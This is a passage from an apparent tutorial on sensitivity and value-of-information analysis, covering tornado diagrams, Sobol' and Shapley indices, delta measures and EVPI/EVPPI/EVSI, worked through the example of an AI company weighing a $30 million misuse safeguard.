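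A range can also be too narrow because the experts were wrong. Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity auditing*, cites the safety model for Yucca Mountain, a proposed US store for radioactive waste. The analysis varied the rate of water seepage through the rock from 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year, but later evidence suggested that the rate might be about 3,000 millimetres a year. If so, no bar drawn over the original range could have shown the problem. Saltelli adds that analysts learn nothing about the importance of inputs they keep fixed. For instance, the example's chart has no bar for the price of the safeguard, even though the price has a switching value.

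If an analyst charts the company's total expected loss instead of the difference between the options, the bar for O runs from $32 million to $334 million. That is more than four times as long as the bar for p, although O can't affect the decision. The mistake is recognizable because no line on the chart can mark where the decision flips. For example, the total is $160 million both if O rises to $140 million, when the safeguard is a waste of money, and if p rises to 0.06, when it just breaks even.

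A tornado diagram uses only the two ends of each input's range, so it cannot show a curve between them. An input that helps up to a point and then does harm could give the same result at both ends and have no bar. Spider diagrams avoid this by plotting the output as a line over many values of each input. But as Kozlova and Yeomans note, these diagrams vary every input by the same percentages, which are seldom realistic. In the safeguard example, the lines for N, p and D would lie on top of one another.

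Setting research priorities takes more than a chart that sorts inputs by sensitivity. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* advises that sensitive inputs need managers' attention and insensitive ones can be ignored. This is reasonable advice for running a business, where a manager may be able to control the input, but weaker advice about what to study. The top bar belongs to p, but the chart doesn't show what a study of p would cost or whether any study could narrow its range. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), which applies tornado diagrams to safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), similarly notes that the piece of evidence with the longest bar may be much harder to strengthen than one with a shorter bar.

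The size of the possible mistake also matters. Even if p is at its 95th percentile, the company loses only $5 million a year by not buying the safeguard. To decide whether to pay for research, it needs to weight that loss by its probability, and the length of a bar does not include that weighting.

### When the simple method is enough

One-way analysis is enough when the model is linear, as Saltelli and colleagues accept. A typical example is a budget that adds up independent costs.

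Varying one input at a time can also be enough for a nonlinear model, with one extra check. If the net benefit only rises or only falls as each input increases, the analyst can set every input to its worst plausible value and then every input to its best. If the decision is the same both times, no combination within the ranges can change it. The small firm's $20,000 safeguard passed this test because it paid for itself even when all three inputs were at half their central values. The AI company's decision fails because the net benefit is about +$161 million when N, p and D are all at their 95th percentiles. That combination is very unlikely, but the company still cannot rely on the bars alone.

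Varying one input at a time is also a quick way to find mistakes early in the work. Signs of a mistake include a bar that points the wrong way or a long bar for an input that shouldn't matter.

Defenders of the method also argue that it is easy to follow. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to interpret, because when only one input has moved, that input must have caused the whole change in the output. A board member can check the end of the bar for p with a calculator: half of 20 × 0.070 × $50 million, minus $30 million, is $5 million. A reviewer who doubts the range can put in another value and see the result at once. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* reports that tornado charts have appeared in presentations to the top management of multinational companies. This openness is an advantage for inputs that nobody can verify, since the only available check is for other people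 to examine the guesses.

This justifies showing the chart but not relying on it alone, because a board that understands the example's tornado diagram perfectly could still wrongly conclude that only p can change the decision. Saltelli and colleagues also suspect that some modellers avoid global methods because an honest spread of results may be too wide to please the client, and use simplicity as an excuse.

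An easy improvement is to add a bar at the bottom of the chart that shows the effect of varying several inputs together. In the example, it would run from −$28.75 million, with N, p and D all at half their means, to +$3.75 million, with all three at 1.5 times their means. It would not show how much each input contributed, but a board could read it as easily as the other bars and would see that it crosses zero.

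## Varying all inputs together

A bar for several inputs moved at once can show that the decision might change, but not how much each input contributes. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs over their distributions and divides the output's uncertainty among them. The most common kind, variance-based analysis, measures that uncertainty by the variance and assigns each input a share.

### Splitting the variance

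The small firm from the first example faces two, four or eight attacks a year with equal probability, and its other two inputs vary by the same factors. Sorting the 27 combinations by the number of attacks gives three groups of nine. The average annual loss is about $272,000 in the group with two attacks, $544,000 with four and $1,089,000 with eight. The variance of these three averages is about 115 billion squared dollars, and the variance of all 27 losses is about 454 billion. The number of attacks therefore explains 25% of the variance. On average, the other 75% would remain after the firm learned the number of attacks.

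The same split works for any model:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)]

Y is the output, Xᵢ is one input, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the mean output for a given value of that input while the others keep varying. The first-order index is the explained part as a share of the whole:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The first-order sensitivity index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the variance in the model's output that would be expected to vanish if Xᵢ were known. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) explain in *sensobol*, a guide to the software package of that name, that the definition averages over all possible values of Xᵢ because nobody knows the true one.

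The total-effect index, which Homma and Saltelli proposed in 1996, reverses the question. It asks how much variance would remain, on average, if every input except Xᵢ were known:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

For the small firm, this means fixing the success probability and the damage, calculating the variance across the three possible numbers of attacks, and averaging over the nine combinations of those two inputs. The result is 42% of the total variance, compared with a first-order index of 25%.

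The gap comes from interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Four extra attacks a year cost the firm much more if each success does $2 million of damage than if it does $500,000. When the inputs are independent, the variance splits exactly into a share for each input alone, a share for each pair, and so on up to a share for all the inputs together. In the small firm, each input alone accounts for 25.4%, each pair for about 7.25%, and all three together for about 2.1%. The total effect of the number of attacks is the sum of every share that involves it: 25.4 + 7.25 + 7.25 + 2.1 = 42%. If an input's effect adds to the effects of the others without interaction, its two indices are equal.

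Three inputs give seven such shares and ten give 1,023, so analysts usually calculate just two indices per input. The first-order index helps an analyst choose which input to investigate to reduce the output's uncertainty the most. The total effect helps an analyst find inputs that can safely be fixed at a single value. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) lists both uses among the standard aims of sensitivity analysis.

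Using the first-order index for both purposes can be badly misleading. Puy and colleagues analyse a simple model of a population that grows towards a ceiling. The growth rate has a first-order index of only 0.03, so it looks unimportant. Its total effect is 0.76, mostly because of its interaction with the starting population, which alone accounts for about 67% of the variance.

### The formula for a product

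For a product of independent inputs, the indices have an exact formula, and no simulation is necessary. It uses cᵢ, the squared coefficient of variation of input i, which is its variance divided by the square of its mean. If M is the mean of the product, the derivation has four steps:

1. The mean of an input's square is its squared mean times (1 + cᵢ). Because the inputs are independent, the mean of Y² is M² times the product of all the (1 + cⱼ). Subtracting M² gives Var(Y) = M² × [∏(1 + cⱼ) − 1], where ∏ means "multiply over all inputs".
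2. If only Xᵢ is known, the expected output is Xᵢ times the means of the others. This quantity varies in proportion to Xᵢ, so its variance is M² × cᵢ.
3. If everything except Xᵢ is known, the output is Xᵢ times a known number, and its variance is that number squared times the variance of Xᵢ. The average over the other inputs is M² × cᵢ × ∏(1 + cⱼ), with input i left out of the product.
4. Dividing by Var(Y) cancels M²:

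Sᵢ = cᵢ / [∏(1 + cⱼ) − 1]

Tᵢ = cᵢ × ∏₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎(1 + cⱼ) / [∏(1 + cⱼ) − 1]

The total effect is the first-order index multiplied by the product of (1 + cⱼ) over all the other inputs. An input therefore interacts strongly with the others when they are very uncertain, even if its own range is narrow.

In the AI company's example, the net benefit is half of N × p × D minus the $30 million price. The formula for a product still applies, because halving the loss divides every variance by four, which cancels in the ratio of variances, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a variance. For a lognormal input, c equals e^(sigma²) − 1, and the denominator here is e^2.33 − 1, or about 9.28.

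| Input | c | First-order index | Total effect | Share of variance of the log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| p | 3.22 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Sum, before rounding | | 0.47 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.47, so 53% of the variance comes from interactions. The interaction between p and D accounts for 31%, almost as much as p alone. The total effects add up to more than one because each interaction counts once for every input in it.

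If the company fixed N at 20 to simplify the model, the variance would fall by 25% and the model would noticeably understate the uncertainty, even though N's first-order index is negligible.

A first-order index is also only an average. Learning p would remove an expected 35% of the variance, but if the company learned that p was 0.07, the standard deviation of the net benefit would rise from about $30 million to about $42 million, because errors in N and D change the net benefit more when p is high.

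### Choosing the scale and the output

The last column of the table uses the logarithm of the misuse loss, which turns the product into a sum. Each input's share of the variance is then its squared sigma divided by 2.33. The shares add to one, so there are no interactions. Under the same model and company beliefs, interactions account for over half of the variance of the loss in dollars.

Here the ranking is the same on both scales, but the sizes change a lot, with D going from 0.10 to 0.27. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a groundwater study, also notes that the indices change under a logarithm, though its analysts expected the same inputs to be important on both scales. That may not always happen. *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019) reports that, in a model of nanoparticle formation, taking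 the logarithm of one output made the uncertainty intervals of the indices too wide to draw any conclusion. It also warns that results for a transformed output cannot always be converted back.

A company that uses the expected-cost rule should analyse the loss in dollars, because the rule adds up dollars. The logarithm of the loss is useful for explaining why estimates differ by large factors.

Choosing the wrong output is a worse mistake than choosing the wrong scale. If the analyst studies the company's total expected loss without the safeguard, N × p × D + O, then O accounts for 82% of the variance and p has a first-order index of only 0.06, because the variance of O is about 17,200 (in squared millions of dollars) and that of the misuse loss is about 3,700. With the safeguard, the misuse loss shrinks and O accounts for 95%. Both calculations are correct, but as with a tornado diagram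 of the total loss, the top-ranked input cannot affect the decision.

### Estimating the indices by simulation

Most models are not simple products, so analysts estimate the indices from samples. The most direct method is slow because the analyst has to run the model many times at each of many values of p to find the mean output for each value. With 10,000 values per input and 10,000 runs per value, three inputs would need 300 million runs.

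The standard method, which Puy and colleagues set out, reuses the same runs. For k inputs and a sample of n rows:

1. Draw a table A with n rows and k columns, where each row holds one random value of every input. Draw a second, independent table B of the same size.
2. For each input, make a copy of A and replace that input's column with the one from B. This gives k mixed tables.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the mixed tables.
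4. For an input's total effect, take the difference between the outputs for A and for its mixed table in each row. Square it, halve it, average over the rows and divide by the variance of the output.
5. For its first-order index, subtract the output for A from the output for the mixed table in each row, and multiply by the output for B. Average over the rows and divide by the variance.

Suppose a row of A has N = 20, p = 0.01 and D = $40 million, and the same row of B has N = 15, p = 0.03 and D = $60 million. The mixed row for p is N = 20, p = 0.03 and D = $40 million. The net benefit is −$26 million for the row of A and −$18 million for the mixed row. These rows differ only in p, so the $8 million difference is the effect of changing p. Half its square, 32, is this row's contribution to the total effect. The mixed row and the row of B share only the value of p, so if their outputs tend to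 be high or low together, p must be the reason. Step 5 measures that tendency.

The method takes n model runs for A, n for B and n for each of the k mixed tables, or n(k + 2) in total. Three inputs and 10,000 rows require 50,000 runs. A spreadsheet can do that many for the example in seconds, but a simulation that takes a minute per run would need almost five weeks on one processor.

Several formulas can be used for step 4. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight of them on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs, using at most 1,000 runs. Jansen's formula, given above, was among the most accurate both for ranking inputs and for estimating their total-order indices.

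The estimates can still be poor if the sample is too small. These are the main warning signs:

- An input's first-order index is clearly negative or larger than its total effect, or the first-order indices of independent inputs add up to more than one. None of these can be true of the exact values.
- The indices move noticeably when the analyst doubles n.
- The confidence intervals are wide. Analysts usually get these intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the indices many times from rows drawn at random, with repeats, from the original sample.
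- A dummy input, which the model does not use, receives an index similar to that of a real one.

One demonstration in *sensobol*, by Puy and colleagues, uses a test function with eight inputs and 1,024 rows, which requires 10,240 runs. The most important input has an estimated first-order index of 0.72 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.85) and a total effect of 0.80 (0.73 to 0.87). The intervals overlap, although the two indices differ when calculated exactly. The third input's total effect is 0.035, which is too small to distinguish from the dummy input's.

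Puy and colleagues warn that lognormal inputs can produce outliers that seriously bias a small sample. The company's example is a severe case, with about 80% of the variance coming from the 1% of cases in which the misuse loss is above $217 million. With 10,000 random draws, the standard error of the estimated variance is larger than the variance itself, and reducing it to 10% of the variance would take about 1.4 million draws. For the variance of the log loss, 10,000 draws give a standard error of about 1.4%. Sensitivity indices for a heavily skewed loss may therefore look plausible but be mostly noise, so it is worth checking them against an exact formula wherever one exists.

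### Using runs that already exist

An analyst who has already run an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation cannot use the swapped-column method without running the model again. da Veiga, Gamboa and colleagues (2023), in *New estimation of Sobol' indices using kernels*, compare it with methods that need only one sample. (Sobol' indices is the usual name for the variance shares.)

The simplest such method sorts the runs by one input, splits the list into bins and calculates the variance of the bins' average outputs, as with the small firm's three groups. A finer version multiplies each run's output by that of the next run in the sorted list. The two runs have almost the same value of the sorted input and unrelated values of the others, so they act like the pairs in step 5. One sample of n runs then gives the first-order index of every input, however many inputs there are.

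Estimating from a single sample requires an extra assumption that the output changes smoothly with the input, which the swapped-column method doesn't need. Total effects are also harder to estimate this way, since the analyst must find runs that nearly match on *all the other* inputs. Da Veiga and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour methods keep their normal accuracy for groups of up to three inputs, which would be enough for the example but not for a model with ten inputs.

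*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) describes how to estimate first-order indices from a fixed dataset when nobody can run the model again. The method fits a machine-learning model to the data and calculates the indices from that model's predictions. This can work well if the fitted model is accurate and the inputs are independent, but it does not help with an input that has no data.

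When a simulation is slow to run and has many inputs, a quicker screening step can come first. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) surveys methods that average the squared slope of the output with respect to each input over the whole input space. For an input distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the total effect is at most this average divided by the product of π² and the output variance. An input can therefore be safely fixed if this bound is small, but a large bound doesn't show that the input matters. For strongly nonlinear models, ranking inputs by their average squared slopes may give a very different order from ranking them by their total effects.

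### Comparing whole distributions

Variance is a single number and may describe a skewed output badly. Rahman (2015), in *The f-Sensitivity Index*, gives the example of a model that adds up several independent inputs with the same variance but differently shaped distributions. These inputs all have the same first-order index, even if one follows a bell curve and another represents a rare, extreme event.

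The delta index, which Emanuele Borgonovo introduced in 2007, compares the output's whole distribution before and after learning an input:

δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the probability density of the output and f(y | Xᵢ) is its density once Xᵢ is known. Half the area between the two curves is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Delta is that share averaged over the possible values of Xᵢ. It is 0 if Xᵢ and the output are independent, and it cannot exceed 1.

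In the company's example, delta is 0.11 for N, 0.37 for p and 0.20 for D. So learning p would move, on average, 37% of the probability to different values of the net benefit. Delta does not depend on whether the output scale is the loss, its logarithm or the net benefit, because converting between them does not change how much two distributions overlap.

Delta can also rank inputs differently from the total effect. For one three-input test function, *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) gives total effects of 0.56, 0.44 and 0.24 but deltas of 0.23, 0.39 and 0.09, so the second input ranks above the first by delta.

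Kozlova and Yeomans advise that delta is the better choice when the output is very skewed or has several peaks, but they point out that a distance between distributions is harder to interpret than a share of variance. The deltas also do not add up to one, and estimating whole densities takes more data or more careful smoothing than estimating a variance.

### Inputs that depend on one another

The split of the variance requires independent inputs. If attackers who succeed more often also do more damage, learning p would tell the company something about D as well. Suppose that the logarithms of p and D have a correlation of 0.5. On the logarithmic scale there are no interactions, so any oddity in the indices must come from this correlation:

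| Input | First-order index | Total effect | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| p | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Sum | 1.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The first-order index for p now includes part of D's influence, while its total effect counts only the variation left in p once D is known. The first-order indices add up to much more than one and exceed the total effects, so the difference between the two no longer measures interaction. Both indices are still well defined, but they can't be read as shares of the output variance.

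Shapley effects solve this with an idea from game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among partners. Here the partners are the inputs, and a group's value is the share of the variance expected to vanish if all its inputs were known. An input's Shapley effect is the value it adds to the inputs already learned, averaged over every order in which the company could learn them all. Iooss and Prieur show that these effects are never negative and always add up to one, whether or not the inputs are dependent. If the inputs are independent, each interaction is shared equally among the inputs involved. In the original example, with independent inputs and the loss in dollars, the Shapley effects are 0.12 for N, 0.58 for p and 0.30 for D.

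This makes Shapley effects the better choice when inputs depend on one another and readers want percentages. However, D's Shapley effect of 0.30 does not show that its first-order share is only 0.10. Iooss and Prieur also note that if each of two inputs exactly determines the other, both get the same effect, even if the model uses only one of them. Calculating the effects also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of inputs. Iooss and Prieur describe a faster algorithm that samples some of the orders at random, and recommend replacing a slow model with a fast approximation.

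### Sorting runs by which option is better

In Monte Carlo filtering, the analyst runs an ordinary simulation, sorts the runs by whether the result is above or below a threshold that matters to the user, and compares the distributions of each input in the two groups. An input with the same distribution in both groups does not help to separate them by itself. The usual measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

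The natural threshold for the company is a net benefit of zero, which corresponds to a misuse loss of $60 million. The safeguard pays for itself in about 7% of cases:

| Input | Mean when the safeguard pays | Mean when it does not | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 27 | 19 | 0.27 |
| p | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
| D | $104 million | $46 million | 0.44 |
| O | $100 million | $100 million | 0 |

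A board can read this table without knowing what variance is. On average, p is more than five times as high in the cases where the safeguard would be worth buying as in the others.

According to *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018), the method comes from environmental research by Spear and Hornberger in 1980, and later users have often lost its original purpose by dividing the output into more or less arbitrary regions. A switching value avoids this because the decision sets the threshold. There are also versions of delta (*Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis*, 2019) and Shapley effects (*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, 2021) for the event that an output crosses a threshold.

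Among these methods, filtering relates most directly to the decision, but it can miss an input whose high values matter in some combinations and low values in others, since the two may cancel out in the comparison. It also counts a case where the safeguard would gain $100,000 the same as one where it would gain $500 million. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) weights each case by the money at stake.

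### When the spread does not matter

The price of the safeguard dropped out of the variance formula, so the indices are the same at every price. The first-order index of p is 0.35 and its total effect is 0.85 at $100,000 a year, at the actual price of $30 million, and at $300 million. Yet the company should clearly buy the safeguard at $100,000, when it would pay for itself in about 99% of cases, and clearly refuse it at $300 million, when it would do so in about 0.1%.

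An input can also be decisive but account for little of the variance. Suppose the vendor has not yet fixed the price, which is equally likely to be anything from $8 million to $12 million. That range includes the price's switching value of $10 million, so the price is decisive, but it accounts for only about 0.14% of the variance of the net benefit. Choosing wrongly because of the price would cost at most $2 million on average, so the small index is not entirely misleading.

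Variance measures how far the output spreads, without regard to where the decision changes. If almost all of the spread is on one side of the switching value, even the input with the largest index is hardly worth investigating. At a price of $300 million, p would have to reach 0.6, thirty times its mean, before it alone could make the safeguard worth buying.

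## Pricing what it would be worth to know an input

The variance shares don't show how much the company should pay for a study of p. Value-of-information analysis puts a price on the result by comparing the decision the company would make with it to the decision it would make without it.

### The three quantities

The calculation comes in three versions, which differ in how much the company would learn before deciding:

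- The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from knowing every input.
- The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from knowing one input, or one group of inputs.
- The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a real, imperfect study.

All three are averages, because the company has to decide whether to pay for the information before it knows what the answer will be. If u(a, X) is the net benefit of option a when the inputs have the values X, the formulas are:

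EVPI = E[maxₐ u(a, X)] − maxₐ E[u(a, X)]

EVPPI = E[maxₐ E[u(a, X) | Xᵢ]] − maxₐ E[u(a, X)]

EVSI = E[maxₐ E[u(a, X) | Z]] − maxₐ E[u(a, X)]

Here maxₐ means "the highest value among the options", and Z is the result of the study. The last term, which is the same in each formula, is the expected net benefit of choosing now, when the company averages over everything it doesn't know and then picks the best option. In the other term, the company learns something, picks the best option given what it learned, and then averages over what it might have learned.

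For the small firm with 27 equally likely combinations, the safeguard costs $150,000 a year and halves an expected loss of about $635,000, so without further information the firm should buy it. In 10 of the combinations, the safeguard would save less than it costs. The shortfall is $125,000 in one of them, $100,000 in three and $50,000 in six, or $725,000 in total. Dividing by 27 gives an EVPI of about $27,000 a year. If the firm could learn only the number of attacks, it would decide against the safeguard only if there were going to be two, because the safeguard then saves $136,000 on average, $14,000 less than it costs. Avoiding that loss one time in three is worth about $4,600 a year.

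### Information that cannot change the choice

At a price of $20,000, the same safeguard pays for itself in all 27 combinations, so the EVPI is zero. Information that cannot change the choice has no value in this calculation.

Suppose one option, a*, is best whatever the value of Xᵢ. The company then always picks a*, so the left-hand term of the EVPPI is E[E[u(a*, X) | Xᵢ]]. Averaging the conditional averages gives the overall average, E[u(a*, X)]. An option that is best for every value of Xᵢ is also best on average, so the right-hand term is E[u(a*, X)] too, and the EVPPI is zero.

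The value of information can't be negative under the expected-cost rule, because the company can ignore the news and keep its original choice. For the same reason, a study that informs the company only about p can't be worth more than knowing p exactly, which can't be worth more than knowing everything. The EVPPI is therefore the most that any study of p alone could be worth, and the company can reject a study that costs more without working out how accurate it would be.

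Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, express the value of knowing an input as the probability that the information changes the decision multiplied by the average gain when it does. Knowing an input can be worth little because it is unlikely to change the decision, or because the options are nearly equally good when it does.

### A formula for two options

For a choice between installing a safeguard and doing nothing, there is an exact formula when the benefit B is lognormal with mean m and log-spread s. If the safeguard costs K, a company that knew B would install it only when B exceeds K, and its expected net benefit would be

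E[max(B − K, 0)] = (the part of B's mean that comes from values above K) − K × P(B > K)

1. The logarithm of B follows a bell curve with mean ln m − s²/2 and standard deviation s. The probability that B exceeds K is therefore Φ(d₂), where d₂ = (ln(m/K) − s²/2) / s and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x.
2. To find how much of the mean comes from values above K, weight each value of B by its size. For a lognormal, this moves the bell curve of the logarithm to the right by s² and leaves its width alone. The share is therefore Φ(d₁), where d₁ = d₂ + s = (ln(m/K) + s²/2) / s.
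3. The expected net benefit with the information is m Φ(d₁) − K Φ(d₂).
4. Subtract what the best option already yields, which is m − K if the company would install anyway and zero if it would not:

value of information = m Φ(d₁) − K Φ(d₂) − max(m − K, 0)

This formula matches the Black–Scholes price of a stock option, apart from the discounting. Like an option, information gives the company the right, but not the obligation, to act, in this case by installing the safeguard.

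In the AI company's example, m is $10 million a year and K is $30 million, so the last term is zero. If the company learned all the inputs, s would be the square root of 2.33, or about 1.53. That makes d₁ 0.043 and d₂ −1.483, and the EVPI is 10 × 0.517 − 30 × 0.069, or $3.10 million a year. If the company learned only p, it would still use the means of N and D, so the expected benefit would vary only as much as p does, and s would be 1.2.

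| What the company learns | s | Chance that it would install | Average gain when it does | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| N | 0.5 | 0.7% | $5.8m | $0.04m |
| D | 0.8 | 3.8% | $13.4m | $0.51m |
| p | 1.2 | 6.5% | $28.0m | $1.82m |
| p and D | 1.44 | 6.9% | $40.1m | $2.77m |
| N, p and D | 1.53 | 6.9% | $44.9m | $3.10m |

Knowing p and D together is worth $2.77 million, more than the $2.33 million total of their separate values. The misuse loss has to triple before the safeguard pays for itself, and a high p and a high D often reach that point together when neither would alone. Knowing N is worth $40,000 a year by itself, but about a third of a million dollars a year to a company that already knew p and D.

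Straub and colleagues note that the value of knowing a group of inputs can also be less than the sum of their individual values. This happens in the example if the safeguard costs $10 million, which puts the company at its switching value. Knowing p is then worth $4.5 million a year and knowing D $3.1 million, but knowing both is worth only $5.3 million, because either one is often enough to settle a close decision.

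The price of the safeguard has a large effect on the value of every input:

| Price of the safeguard | Best option now | EVPI | EVPPI of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Install | about $430 | about $15 |
| $10 million | Either | $5.55m | $4.51m |
| $30 million | Do not install | $3.10m | $1.82m |
| $300 million | Do not install | $0.30m | $0.04m |

The first-order index of p is 0.35 in all four rows. A company that could buy the safeguard for $100,000 should not pay more than $15 a year to learn the value of p.

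### What a real study is worth

No study will reveal p exactly, but suppose one would cut the log-spread of p from 1.2 to 0.9. Before the study, the company doesn't know what its new estimate will be, and the formula uses the log-spread of that estimate, s. The squares of s and the remaining log-spread add up to the square of the original, so s = √(1.2² − 0.9²) = √0.63 ≈ 0.79. The formula then gives an EVSI of about $0.49 million a year.

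The study removes 44% of the variance of the logarithm of p but delivers only 27% of the value of knowing p, because the company's estimate has to triple before it acts, and small changes don't affect its decision. A study that halved the spread to 0.6 would be worth $1.23 million a year.

These studies need not be very precise. An estimate with a log-error of 1.36, which puts it within a factor of 3.9 of the truth about two times in three, is enough to reduce the spread to 0.9, even though it is less precise than the company's existing belief. Reducing the spread to 0.6 takes an estimate that comes within a factor of two just as often.

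A study that costs $2 million and is worth $0.49 million a year to the company pays for itself if the answer stays useful for just over four years, ignoring discounting. The study is not worth buying if the answer will be out of date after two years, which is a real possibility for AI because new models and new defences both change p. The study is worth more if it informs more decisions. If three developers face the same choice with the same stakes, the answer is worth almost $1.5 million a year to them together, so a shared study would pay for itself within two years, although no single developer would pay for it alone over that period.

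### Computing the value without a formula

Most models have no such formula. As Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues (2007) explain in *Calculating Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information in Cost-Effectiveness Models*, the EVPPI contains two nested averages, and the usual way to estimate it is a simulation with one loop inside another:

1. Draw a value of p.
2. Hold it fixed, draw many values of the other inputs, and average the net benefit of each option.
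3. Record the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat for many values of p, average the recorded figures, and subtract the expected net benefit of the best option without information.

A nested simulation with 10,000 draws in each of its two loops takes 100 million model runs for one input. At one minute per run, that is about 190 years of computing time.

Cutting the inner loop to save time introduces a bias. An average of a few runs is noisy, and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be an overestimate, so the result comes out too high. With a single inner draw, the procedure picks the best option for each complete set of inputs, as a company with perfect information would. In the example it would give $3.10 million for p instead of $1.82 million, however many values of p the analyst drew. Oakley et al. propose an algorithm that uses a moderate number of runs to estimate the bias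 and the width of the confidence interval, so that an analyst can choose the size of both loops. They acknowledge that even this may take too many runs for a slow model.

Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, get rid of the inner loop by using regression, that is, by fitting a curve through the results of an ordinary simulation:

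1. Run the Monte Carlo simulation once, and store the inputs and the net benefit of every option in each run.
2. For each option, plot the net benefit against p and fit a smooth curve. The scatter around the curve comes from the other inputs, so the height of the curve estimates the average net benefit for that value of p. The inner loop was there to supply this average.
3. In each run, read off the curves at that run's p and note which option is highest.
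4. Average the highest values, and subtract the average for the option that is best overall.

In the example, the true curve for installing is a straight line, 500p − 30 in millions of dollars, and the line for doing nothing is zero. In a run with p = 0.08, N = 10 and D = $30 million, the safeguard loses $18 million, but a company that knew only p would expect a gain of $10 million and would install it. Straub and colleagues recommend a variation that uses the curve only to choose the option and then averages the actual net benefits of the chosen options, so this run would count as −18 instead of +10. Errors in the curve then matter only where they lead to the wrong choice.

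The same method gives the value of a real study. For each run, the analyst simulates a result the study might have produced, here by adding a random error to the logarithm of p, and then fits the curve to the simulated results instead of to p. This requires no further runs of the risk model.

Straub and colleagues say that fitting the regression is straightforward for a single input but harder for larger groups of inputs, and that they know of no software library that handles groups of around ten automatically. Regression also cannot remove the sampling noise of a skewed loss. With 10,000 runs of the example, the estimate of the $3.10 million EVPI has a standard error of about $0.27 million, or 9%.

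When failures are rare, an ordinary simulation wastes most of its runs on cases where nothing goes wrong. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) uses only the runs that end in failure. If an input value is three times as common among the failures as among all cases, the probability of failure at that value is three times the average. In a test on a simple structural component, estimates from only 100 failures were on average within 4% of the exact values, though for the least important input they varied by 22% from one repetition to the next.

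### The case for EVPPI as a sensitivity measure

Some analysts argue that the EVPPI should replace other sensitivity measures whenever a model is used to inform a decision. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, objected that the measures then common in medicine reflected how likely a decision was to change but not how much the change would matter. Because changing the decision often gains little, they wrote, such measures can greatly overstate how sensitive a problem is.

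Their paper of the following year tests this on a published analysis of treatments for pyriform sinus cancer, a cancer of the throat. The best option was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival (weeks of life weighted by their quality). The original analysts had varied several inputs alone and in pairs, and concluded that the choice was sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen gave the inputs probability distributions, based on the ranges and comments in the original article, and calculated the information values. Knowing all the inputs was worth about six weeks, or 5.6% of the 108. Knowing any one of those five was worth at most 1.2%. The most valuable single input was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which is not among the inputs the original analysts had varied.

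The mismatch in ranking is more convincing than the claim that the problem is hardly sensitive. That claim depends on comparing the value of the information with the 108 weeks that one patient can expect, but the answer would serve every later patient with the disease. A value of 1% is about one week per patient, or some 20 years of good-quality life for a thousand patients. Felli and Hazen leave the decision maker to judge what size of gain is significant.

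Oakley (2009), in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models*, makes a similar objection to variance-based indices, that uncertainty as measured by variance may not be the same as uncertainty about the best decision. The two agree when someone must choose a number a to match an unknown quantity Y, such as a system's capacity to match demand, and the loss from a mismatch is (Y − a)². The best choice is then the mean of Y, and the expected loss is the variance of Y. Learning Xᵢ reduces the expected loss by Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]), and dividing by the EVPI, which is the whole variance, gives the first-order index. So a first-order index is also an information value, but for a decision in which overshooting is as bad as undershooting and the loss grows with the square of the error, unlike the choice of whether to buy a safeguard.

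The 2021 paper on reliability compares the two approaches for a choice between leaving a structure alone and repairing it. In one case, the foundation of an offshore wind turbine has about a 0.04% chance of failing. An input describing the load on the foundation accounts for 70% of the variance of the logarithm of this probability, while the rate at which the soil gets stronger with depth accounts for less than 5%. When a repair costs a ten-thousandth as much as a failure, the load input also has 63% of the four inputs' total information value, and the soil input has almost none. When a repair costs a thousandth as much as a failure, the soil input has 34% and the load input 28%.

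The order of those last two is not reliable, since each estimate varied by about a quarter between repeated simulations. The rise from nothing to a third is much too large to be noise. It happens because the cheap repair is worth doing unless the risk turns out to be lower than expected, while the expensive one is not worth doing unless the risk turns out to be higher. Inputs differ in how far they can raise or lower the risk, and a variance index combines the two directions.

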